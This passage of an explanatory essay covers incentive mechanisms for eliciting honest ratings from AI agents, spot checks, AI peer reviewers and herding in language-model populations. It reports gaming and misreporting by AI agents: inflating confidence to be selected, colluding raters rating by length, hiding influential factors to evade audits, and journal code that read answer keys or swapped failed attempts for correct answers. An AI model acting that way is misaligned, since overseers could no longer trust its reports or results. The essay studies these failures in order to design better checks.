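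Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain more generally why such rules work. They propose setting each rater's reward to the *mutual information* between its reports and another rater's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. A rater can't increase this reward by altering its impressions before reporting them, whether it exaggerates, merges grades or adds random errors. At best, the change leaves the reward the same, as relabelling the grades does.

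One of their measures adds up the absolute values of Δ. Honest agents in the example score 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, twice what they earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If one agent is lenient and reports "good" for half of the programs it finds to be bad, its score and its partner's both fall to 0.18. Agents that always say "good" score zero.

With a very large number of similar tasks, some of these payments make honesty the best choice whatever the other raters do. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, which only holds if the others are honest too. But the payments don't make an agent read when nobody else does, since every strategy then earns zero. Kong and Schoenebeck find that an agent will make the effort only if it expects enough of the others to, and that this number rises with the effort reading takes. They also prove that, in certain settings, no truthful mechanism can pay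 more for honest answers than for relabelled ones unless the operator has prior knowledge of the raters' likely answers.

### Asking raters for predictions

The rules that compare tasks don't work if there is only one thing to rate. For that case, Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum* (2004) asks every rater for two reports, its own rating and a prediction of how many others will give each rating. The main part of a rater's score is

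ln(actual share giving its rating / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part rewards accurate predictions. The first part pays raters for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose a very large group of honest agents rates a good program. Then 80% find it good and predict that 68% of the group will say so. The other 20% find it bad and predict that 32% will say "good". The geometric mean of these predictions is 58%, but the actual share is 80%, so each agent that said "good" scores ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31. Each agent that said "bad" scores −0.62, because only 20% said "bad" and the geometric mean of the predictions for "bad" was 37%.

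An agent that finds the program good can't be sure that it is, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.62, or about 0.13, for saying "good" and −0.43 for saying "bad". If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone else will too, this part of the score is zero.

The operator doesn't need to know any of the probabilities, but the agents must share starting beliefs. Kong and Schoenebeck describe Prelec's guarantee as an honest equilibrium in which raters receive at least as much in total as in any other equilibrium. The main weakness of Prelec's method is that the theory assumes infinitely many raters, even to make honesty an equilibrium. Later versions work with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that one of them awards the maximum when everyone blindly gives the same answer.

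Predictions may be easier to get from AI agents than from people. Shnayder and colleagues preferred mechanisms that ask only for ratings, partly because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and because forms that ask for them are cumbersome. A language model can easily add a percentage to its review, though the percentage may not be accurate.

All these rules compare grades, so they don't directly apply to written reviews. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) extends peer prediction to text.

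### Risk and shared mistakes

Most of these guarantees apply to average scores, so an honest rater can still lose points by chance. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest agent in the example has a 34% chance of gaining a point, a 50% chance of getting zero and a 16% chance of losing a point. An agent in a group that always says "good" gets zero every time. If the operator drops any rater whose score is below zero after one comparison, always saying "good" is safer. If the operator waits until after many comparisons, an honest agent's risk of having a score below zero is small.

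Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stronger standard. Honest raters should be at least as likely to reach any given score as they would be with any other strategy. Honesty then remains the best choice even when rewards depend on passing a threshold. They found that no existing mechanism meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for ratings with two possible values.

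Raters can also coordinate on something other than the quality of the work. Two agents could agree to call a program good whenever it is longer than usual. If half the programs are longer than usual, the agents' ratings always match on the same program and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, compared with 0.18 for reading the programs. Some researchers therefore favour spot checks, which test a random sample directly against the truth, but Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that checking enough of the work to create the right incentives is very wasteful.

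This can happen even if agents don't coordinate. Two copies of one model that make all the same mistakes would also earn 0.5 points for honest reports, nearly three times as much as two independent raters. An operator could choose reference raters that run on different models, which would help to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

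## The case for checking the work instead of rating it

Agents that all rate programs by length can earn more from peer prediction than agents that read the programs. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no peer prediction formula can rule this out. They also argued that an operator who can check some of the work may do better without peer prediction altogether.

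The model's motivating example is students marking one another's essays. A student has to read an essay to judge its quality, but can see its length, formatting and spelling mistakes at a glance. Each rater in the model can likewise make an effort to get evidence related to an item's quality. The rater also sees other evidence without effort, which in the simplest version is unrelated to quality and looks the same to every rater.

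The proof relies on the fact that an operator who sees only the ratings, and doesn't know in advance how they should be distributed, can't tell which kind of evidence they come from. Of any two kinds of evidence that raters could report honestly in equilibrium under the operator's payment rule, one pays at least as well as the other, and it may be the one that takes no effort to gather. Raters are then all better off if nobody reads the work, because glancing at it pays at least as well and saves effort. Every payment rule based only on ratings fails in some situation of this kind, though the proof doesn't show how common such situations are.

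### Flat pay and spot checks

The alternative is to rely on spot checks. The operator pays raters for checked ratings according to whether they match what the check found. For unchecked ratings, the operator can use peer prediction or pay a flat amount. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that, under fairly mild conditions, peer prediction requires more checks than flat pay, even though it uses more information. Their proof covers every peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the raters.

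The earlier example shows why. Half the programs are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Reading a program costs four cents and gives the right answer 80% of the time. Suppose a point is worth 40 cents, and the operator scores checked ratings by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using the program's true quality in place of the second rater's rating. On average, an agent that reads earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points, or 12 cents, per checked rating, while an agent that goes by length earns nothing.

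If pay is otherwise flat, reading earns an agent an average of 12 cents times p extra, where p is the chance of a check. This covers the 4-cent cost of reading once p reaches one third.

Now suppose the operator uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the unchecked ratings too. Agents that all go by length earn 0.5 points, or 20 cents, for each of those, while agents that all read earn 0.18 points, or 7.2 cents. Reading pays the group better only if

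7.2(1 − p) + 12p − 4 > 20(1 − p),

which means checking about 68% of the ratings, twice as many as with flat pay.

With flat pay and spot checks, an agent's income doesn't depend on what the other agents do, so its best choice is to read the work whether or not they do. Peer prediction pays agents for matching one another, so spot checks have to outweigh that reward before reading becomes the best choice. Wright and colleagues had already tried flat pay with spot checks in a large university class over three years, and reported that it worked well.

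In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown hold payments fixed, but an operator who pays more can check less. At $4 a point, flat pay would need checks on only 3.3% of ratings. Gao and colleagues also add up payments item by item, whereas paying raters by their rank often motivates them for less money. Their theorem covers only peer-prediction rules under which raters would earn more by ignoring the work than by reading it honestly, even if reading took no effort. Xu and colleagues say this amounts to assuming that peer prediction is worthless.

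In the paper's own simulations, 50 agents each labelled 50 items, and the operator paid them by rank. For getting moderate effort from the agents, Correlated Agreement worked almost as well as checking half the labels, and simple agreement worked better than checking 60%. But these agents always report what they see, and an agent that makes no effort sees only its own random noise, so they have no signal they could observe without effort and coordinate on. The pessimistic assumption that raters do share such a signal seems closer to the truth for AI raters, since copies of one model probably react to length and tidy formatting in much the same way.

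### How many ratings to check

Penalties reduce the number of checks further. Suppose a false rating gains an agent 1 point if nobody notices and costs it 9 points if somebody does. If p is the chance of getting caught, the agent can expect

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p,

which is negative once p is above 10%. Checking just over one rating in ten is therefore enough, as long as the check always exposes a false rating. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the general condition. Apart from any difference in effort between lying and honesty, p has to be at least V/(V + L), where V is the gain and L the loss.

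If a check exposes only half of all false ratings, the operator has to check more than 20% of ratings. The agent also needs something to lose. Xu and colleagues point out that payments can't go below zero in most applications, which rules out harsh penalties. To deter an agent with only two credits to forfeit, the operator would need a one-in-three chance of catching it. Penalties also don't prevent honest mistakes, so an operator who checks a tenth of the ratings will miss about nine tenths of these mistakes.

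At least part of the sample should be random. An operator who checks only the programs that agents rated "good" will never catch an agent marking down a rival. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem. A language model reports how much various factors influenced its answer, and a verifier mostly audits the factors it called important, so the model can avoid scrutiny by reporting that nothing mattered. Setting aside 10% of the audits for factors chosen regardless of the report was enough to make honesty more rewarding than hiding everything in almost all test cases.

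Language models do respond to incentives like these. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, asked six agents how confident they were in their own contributions, knowing that only the two most confident would be selected. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points on average, and 96% of those eligible crossed the cutoff. Adding a strictly proper scoring rule reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed. Under such a rule, a slight exaggeration lowers an agent's expected score very little and can still get it selected.

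Zhou and colleagues then cancelled out the benefit of selection and scored the agents through random audits. In one version, only 0.8% crossed the cutoff, compared with 75% under the scoring rule alone. In both tests, the agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every possible report, so their behavior without one is less clear. Less frequent audits also make payoffs more erratic, because each audited score has to count for more.

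### What the agents' journal found

The fullest evidence from a working population comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study of 936 agents led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint platform alphaXiv. The agents' research was unusually easy to check. According to Maier, most experiments used language models small enough that others could rerun the code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

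One laboratory founded the agents' journal, the *Journal of Agent Research*, in the final week. Its referees read only the text of papers. When they had to stop because the journal had run out of credit, the editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- A program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
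- A prompt gave the model the very functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor issued a warning, and less than two minutes later another agent withdrew its own paper after discovering that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. In all these cases, the code didn't do what the paper claimed. A referee who sees only the paper is unlikely to notice this, however well the journal rewards honesty.

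The text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

That makes them a poor basis for penalties. Suppose an author gains 1 point for hiding a flaw and loses 9 for an objection, as in the earlier calculation. Authors who disclose the flaw are now penalized almost as often as authors who hide it. Hiding it stops raising an author's average score only if the referees read more than 80% of all papers, and at that rate honest authors lose an average of 4.5 points per paper. These rates come from just 16 drafts, so the true figures could be considerably better or worse.

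A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. An editor who treated every major criticism as fatal and ignored the minor ones would have been wrong about 103 of the 276. Still, major criticisms were more than twice as likely as minor ones to overturn the main conclusion, so text reviews may be a useful guide to what to test first.

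In a separate sanity check, the researchers tested 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges on text with its words scrambled, and all 21 failed. This casts doubt on the study's best-known result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans, but the comparison relied on two text-only Gemini models. They rated agent papers about two points higher out of ten than matched human preprints for experimental rigour. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

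Accurate ratings can also cause harm. In the study's controlled trials, agents crowded around an early leader, and they might have done so even if someone had verified the scores.

### AI reviewers against human scores and planted errors

In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference used AI systems as both lead authors and reviewers. Three models scored each of 253 papers from 1 to 6. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.48, so they agreed only moderately on which papers were better.

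Human experts then scored the 79 papers that the models had rated highest, without seeing the models' reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Giving every paper 3.5 would have been more accurate than Gemini's scores, since 3.5 can never be off by more than 2.5. The experts didn't score the papers that the models rejected, some of which may also have been good. A much simpler check, in which the organisers' software looked up every reference online, was more revealing. It flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 56% of submissions.

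Human scores are an imperfect standard too. A NeurIPS presentation on AI reviewers calls past scores subjective and biased, and describes planting errors in papers instead. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale, testing twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They planted 357 errors in total, ranging from typos and sign errors to conclusions that reversed what a cited source had found.

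The table shows the share of errors that some of them found. The first four columns of figures are for astrophysics. Claude Code is a coding agent that here runs the same Claude model with tools. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which must retrieve cited papers and run calculations.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
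| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |

In astrophysics, tools helped Claude find more errors in numbers and mathematics, where a script can settle the question, but only when it used them. With only a one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found 29% of the errors. Even with the detailed prompt, it never fetched a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical did better on citations because it was required to fetch the cited papers.

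The machine-learning results support checking less strongly. GPT-5.5 found 81% of the machine-learning errors just by reading, and tools did not significantly change Claude's results. A strong model can evidently find most mistakes that are visible on the page. But the benchmark has no errors like those in the agents' journal, where the paper looked fine and the code was wrong.

For most of the reviewers, under 10% of objections to the original papers were clearly mistaken. Objections to mathematics were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning among the leading systems. AI judges decided most of these cases, and a human checked the detection results for only one paper.

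Results also depend on the reviewing model and the wording of the prompt. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. *No. 032*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), describes a preprint in which recommendations on the same papers varied sixfold between models. In another experiment, described in *No. 034* (Torres, 2026), changing one prompt more than quadrupled the share of papers that AI reviewers accepted.

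### Work that is hard to check

Defenders of ratings reply that much work can't be run or recomputed. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money. Each biomedical test is slow and expensive, and gives only part of the answer. If an agent proposes a hundred drug targets, someone has to choose which few to test, which means rating the candidates.

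Running the code also can't show whether a result is new or important. In continual learning, the agents' largest area of research, Maier reports that only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of human papers. The comparison favors the humans because their papers had been accepted at leading conferences, while the agents' studies hadn't gone through any similar selection. Still, an agent community that rewarded only reproducible numbers could easily fill up with correct but unimportant work.

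AI judges aren't yet a good substitute for expert opinion on such questions. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and automated judges agreed only weakly with their ratings. A fairly small model trained on those ratings beat the leading models by up to 27%, which suggests that ratings can improve where direct checks aren't available.

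Checks are also expensive. Testing a claim may take hours of computing or an expert's time, while an agent's review costs a few cents. Gusev and Bernal Neira could have read a random tenth of their agents' 1,699 pages in far less time than it would take to read them all. That would have let them estimate how reliable the drafts were overall, but not identify which of the other 1,529 pages contained mistakes.

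A check can also be wrong. Torres cites a World Bank team's account of an audit of 110 published economics and political science articles. The results of 85% were computationally reproducible, yet 26 articles contained substantive coding errors. Rerunning a faulty program gives the same faulty answer. Formal proofs have a related weakness, because a proof checker confirms only the statement written in its language. Torres's *No. 036* gives the example of an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, where the version that passed the proof checker Lean didn't match the theorem in the paper.

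Agents can make the same kind of mistake when they write their own tests, as with the program in the journal that looked up the answer key. Other agents may then copy work because it passed a faulty test. Some agents in Ahmad and Schmidgall's study received thousands of error messages for sending too many requests, then misread them and plotted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Recomputing the graph from the saved files would not have revealed the error, because the result would have been exactly the same.

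## Whether ratings stay informative once agents can see them

A population that can't check all its work has to rely on ratings for the rest. Many rating systems show ratings as they come in so that agents can find good work quickly. But the Condorcet jury theorem applies only if raters make their mistakes independently. Once raters can see a running count, their votes depend partly on earlier votes, even if they are honest and read carefully. The ratings lose more information when raters respond more strongly to the count, and language models seem to respond more strongly than people.

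### How two votes can decide a hundred

Even when all raters behave sensibly, their ratings can leave out most of what they know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls the cause an *informational cascade*. It starts when earlier choices outweigh any evidence an agent could have of its own, so the agent makes the same choice whatever it has found. One of the paper's examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the manuscript.

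In their model, agents decide one at a time. Each has evidence of the same quality and sees all the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them. Suppose agents vote in turn on whether to keep a program that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each reads the code, gets the right impression 70% of the time, and then votes for the verdict it thinks is more likely to be right, or tosses a coin if both are equally likely.

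1. The first agent votes according to what it found.
2. The second agent can tell from that vote what the first one found. If it found the same, it votes the same way. If not, the two findings cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two votes differ, they also cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. But if both votes are to keep the program, it is 75% likely to be good. A contrary finding by the third agent lowers this only to 57%, so it votes to keep the program whatever it found.
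4. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third vote. It faces the same choice as the third agent and also votes to keep the program, as does every agent after it.

Let p be the chance that an agent's impression is right. The first two agents start a cascade on the right verdict with probability p(1 + p)/2 and on the wrong one with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Otherwise their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. For p = 0.7, these outcomes have probabilities of 59.5%, 19.5% and 21%. The chance that the agents eventually settle on the right verdict is therefore

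p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)] = 0.595 / 0.79,

or about 75%. The other quarter of sequences lock onto the wrong verdict. After ten agents, fewer than one sequence in 2,000 is still undecided.

If a hundred agents vote in secret instead, and a coin flip settles any tie, the majority is wrong for fewer than two programs in 100,000. A hundred agents voting in the open are slightly less reliable than three voting in secret, whose majority is right 78% of the time. The tally doesn't show this unreliability, because a cascade on the wrong verdict looks almost unanimous. More accurate agents help, but even if each is right 90% of the time, 6% of sequences still lock onto the wrong verdict.

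The information is lost because agents see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. If agents also published what they found, later agents could add up the findings, and enough contrary findings would reverse the verdict. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so few findings. If a cascade has formed in favour of a program and someone publishes one test that the program failed, the next agent that finds the program bad will vote against it, even if such tests are right only 70% of the time. An occasional public spot check can therefore make agents' own findings affect their votes again.

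### People follow the count only part of the way

Real raters may give their own judgement more or less weight than the model's agents do. Salganik, Dodds and Watts let the same market develop several times to find out how much popularity depends on chance (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to a site where participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

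Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others joined one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started from zero and kept its own counts. In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In another they appeared in a list, with the most downloaded song at the top.

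In the experiment, which became known as Music Lab, visible download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. They also made success less predictable, since the same song could do much better in one world than in another. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. Quality still mattered, if downloads by people who saw no counts are a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

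A single vote can change how later users rate a comment. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that planted votes on comments on a news site similar to Reddit. MIT News reports that it covered 101,281 comments over five months. A planted upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%, but users corrected planted downvotes. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, quality can't explain the difference. A 25% boost could easily reorder comments of similar merit, though it wouldn't lift a comment above one that normally scores twice as high.

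In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), an inferior option keeps a false lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as its share of earlier choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by accident 95% of the early ones did. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to earlier choices, 55% choose A. The following group sees a smaller lead and chooses A less often, so the lead keeps shrinking until the better option overtakes it. *Self-correction* is this return of a popularity ranking towards what independent judges would have chosen.

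Van de Rijt reanalysed earlier experiments and found this pattern in all of them. One was a laboratory version of the cascade model, in which people drew a coloured ball from a hidden urn and earned money for guessing which urn it was. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of people followed them, but when about 64% were wrong, only 57% did. People gave more weight to their own ball than the theory recommends, which kept the errors from lasting.

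In Music Lab, van de Rijt compared the first half of each world's downloads with the second. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the second half was closer to the choices of people who saw no download counts. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a version with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the popularity ranking partway through by showing false download counts. Most songs rose or fell in line with their false counts, but the better songs kept gaining on those that had replaced them until the experiment ended.

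Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 participants. It had seven questions with two possible answers each and gave the less popular answer a false lead of about 93%. Around half of the first hundred people to see the counts chose that answer. By the end, the better answer had overtaken it on all seven questions.

In another version, people could choose only between the answers of two randomly selected predecessors, and if those two agreed, the software recorded their answer automatically. The worse answer kept its lead on two of the seven questions. Although people could resist a misleading count, they couldn't choose an answer they never saw. Station's archive is somewhat similar, since only accepted papers stay there for others to read.

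### Thirteen language models in the same experiment

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Music Lab for language models. It used 48 newly generated songs, so no model could have learned from its training data which were popular. The agents got titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres.

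An agent first sees all 48 titles and picks four. It then reads those four lyrics and decides, for each one, whether to recommend the song to others. Each recommendation adds one to the song's count before the next agent starts. The researchers created 17 worlds for each of 13 models:

- In one independent world of 1,440 agents, nobody saw any counts.
- In eight worlds with *weak influence*, 720 agents each saw the current counts while choosing titles and again while judging lyrics. The titles came in a new random order for every agent.
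- In eight worlds with *strong influence*, 720 agents each saw the same information, but with the most recommended songs at the top. The instructions also mentioned this order.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. No agent could talk to another or act twice, so agents could influence one another only through the counts and the order of the list.

Hashemi and colleagues used three main measures. Two of them use a song's market share, meaning its share of all recommendations in its world.

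*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a world's market shares, p, differ from those in the independent world, q. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all songs, which is also the formula for the expected score lost by giving a false forecast under the logarithmic scoring rule. If independent agents split their recommendations equally between two songs, and agents that see counts split theirs 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count.

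*Unpredictability* is the difference in a song's market share between two worlds with the same model and songs, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

The *change in rank correlation* measures self-correction. The researchers ranked the songs by the recommendations each received in the first half of a world's run and correlated this ranking with the independent one, then did the same for the second half alone. If the correlation rises from the first half to the second, later agents are moving back towards independent judgement.

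Under weak influence, average divergence was about nine times as high among the models as among people, and under strong influence it was four times as high. With the ranked list, the models' divergence averaged 1.19, which is about what a population would score if it gave every recommendation to a set of songs that together get only 30% of recommendations from independent agents.

The worlds also ended up very different. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds, which is more than the average song's share of 2.1%. If two worlds had no recommended songs in common, the average difference would be 4.2 points. Two halves of the independent population differed by 0.28 points.

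The five reasoning models did much better than the eight run in a non-reasoning mode, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. With the ranked list, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people with the ranked list, but all 13 models were more unpredictable than people when the order was random.

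Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to diverge less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Thirteen models are too few to tell whether reasoning, size or training explains the pattern.

The first 30 agents had a large effect on what followed. The table shows the correlation between final market shares and those in the independent world, and between shares among the first 30 agents and those among all later agents. A value of 1 is a perfect correlation.

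| Population | Match with independent world, weak | Match with independent world, strong | First 30 and later agents, weak | First 30 and later agents, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Average, reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
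| Average, other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

With Gemma 3 4B and a ranked list, the first 30 agents practically determined what the other 690 recommended, and the model's independent preferences hardly mattered. High values in the last two columns don't prove herding, because if a model has strong preferences, its first 30 agents will make similar recommendations to later ones even when no agent sees a count. The gap between the two kinds of correlation is more informative. Under strong influence, it averaged 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for the others.

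People's choices moved back towards independent judgement, with the average correlation rising from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A population that is already near its independent ranking, as GPT-5's was, has little to correct, so the lack of change isn't much of a failure. It is more worrying for the models that ended up far from their independent choices, though Hashemi and colleagues note that these populations might still have recovered in a longer run.

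### Whether the set-up explains the difference

Hashemi and colleagues compared their agents with the original Music Lab data instead of running a new experiment with people, so the two groups did different tasks. People listened to music, chose how many songs to try, and downloaded songs. Agents read lyrics and made recommendations, always for four songs. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. Any of these differences could have affected the ratios of nine and four, so measuring the gap properly would require a matched human experiment.

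The agents also could tell almost nothing about a song's quality from its title when they chose which songs to read, so the count may well have been the best information they had. People had much the same problem, but they were also looking at a website and listening to music, while an agent's prompt contained little besides a persona, the titles and the counts. Hashemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in every reasoning log. Counts might have less influence on an agent that can run a program or follow a proof.

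People tend to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order is random, whereas most of the models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. This difference probably makes the agents look better than they are, because some of the human divergence with the ranked list probably came from position and not from the counts. That could explain why the gap between people and agents was narrower with the ranked list than with random order.

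Nobody rewarded the agents for choosing well, but *Of Songs and Men*, a mathematical study of Music Lab, reports that the human participants had no such reward either. The lack of a reward therefore can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, but it does limit how far the result applies to reviewing code or proofs. A song has no correct rating, so high divergence means that agents recommended different songs from those they would have chosen alone, not that they made mistakes.

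Agents may copy too readily even when good choices are rewarded. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared people, language models and two standard search algorithms on a task in which connected participants looked for the highest payoff. The language models copied more than any other group. The correlation between how often an individual copied and how much it earned was between 0.87 and 0.90 for the algorithms but only 0.25 for the language models in their default form, which suggests that the language models often copied without much regard to whether the choice was good. This fits the crowding around early leaders in the trials Maier describes.

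All the agents in each population of the music experiment also ran on the same model. Their personas gave them different tastes, but presumably left them with much the same tendency to follow a count. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test mixed populations, where less suggestible models might stop a cascade before it took hold, or more suggestible ones might amplify it.

The choice of model already makes a large difference. AutoScientists runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the steadier models in the experiment, while RepuNet used GPT-4o mini, one of the least steady. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks to fall as models improve, but warn that harder tasks, social pressure or rewards for conforming could raise it again.

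### Votes in the wild

Moltbook, the Reddit-like site for agents, shows counts to agents outside any experiment. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, from the site's launch in January until early October 2026. Attention was *heavy-tailed*, meaning most posts got very little and a few got an enormous amount.

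Very unequal popularity can have causes other than cascades. Some posts may be much better than others, or agents may share the same tastes. In the music experiment, Hashemi and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 when a single song gets everything. Even agents that saw no counts, and so could not influence one another, averaged 0.45, compared with about 0.34 for people who saw counts in the random grid.

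Early arrival is another possible cause. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) divided Moltbook's agents into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent, and the latest averaged 1.9. A few highly upvoted agents account for much of this gap, since the medians were 21 and 1. The earliest agents also had more time to collect votes and may have posted better material. The study could not separate these explanations from a feedback loop in which attention attracts more attention.

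Another agent community left a more useful record, because researchers could see what each agent had in front of it before it wrote. In June 2026, thousands of agents found a small public wiki they could edit and used it to help one another pass a timed test. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used simple models in which agents copy whatever is visible. The models reproduced several features of the wiki, including the heavy-tailed distribution of the number of agents that met on a page. Copying is therefore enough to produce such patterns, but other processes can produce them too, so a heavy tail on another site doesn't show that copying caused it.

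Votes on Moltbook differ from votes on human sites. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments as another has roughly ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only about six times as many, because upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power of 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes or arguments in the comments could explain the difference, and none of them did.

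Downvotes made up just 0.3% of the 13.5 million votes in the main Moltbook sample. A low vote count could therefore mean either that agents disliked a post or that few of them read it. And because agents almost never downvote an overrated post, it can drop in the ranking only if other posts gain more upvotes.

Upvotes correlated more strongly with the author's karma (rank correlation 0.48) than with the length of the discussion (0.32). Agents might be voting for established names, but good authors would also earn both karma and upvotes. Karma itself comes from other agents' approval, so it would probably correlate with upvotes to some extent in any case.

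A cascade on Moltbook would also end quickly. After 24 hours, a post has 99.4% of the upvotes it will have after 72 hours. These data contain only one snapshot per day, so they can't show whether early votes attracted later ones.

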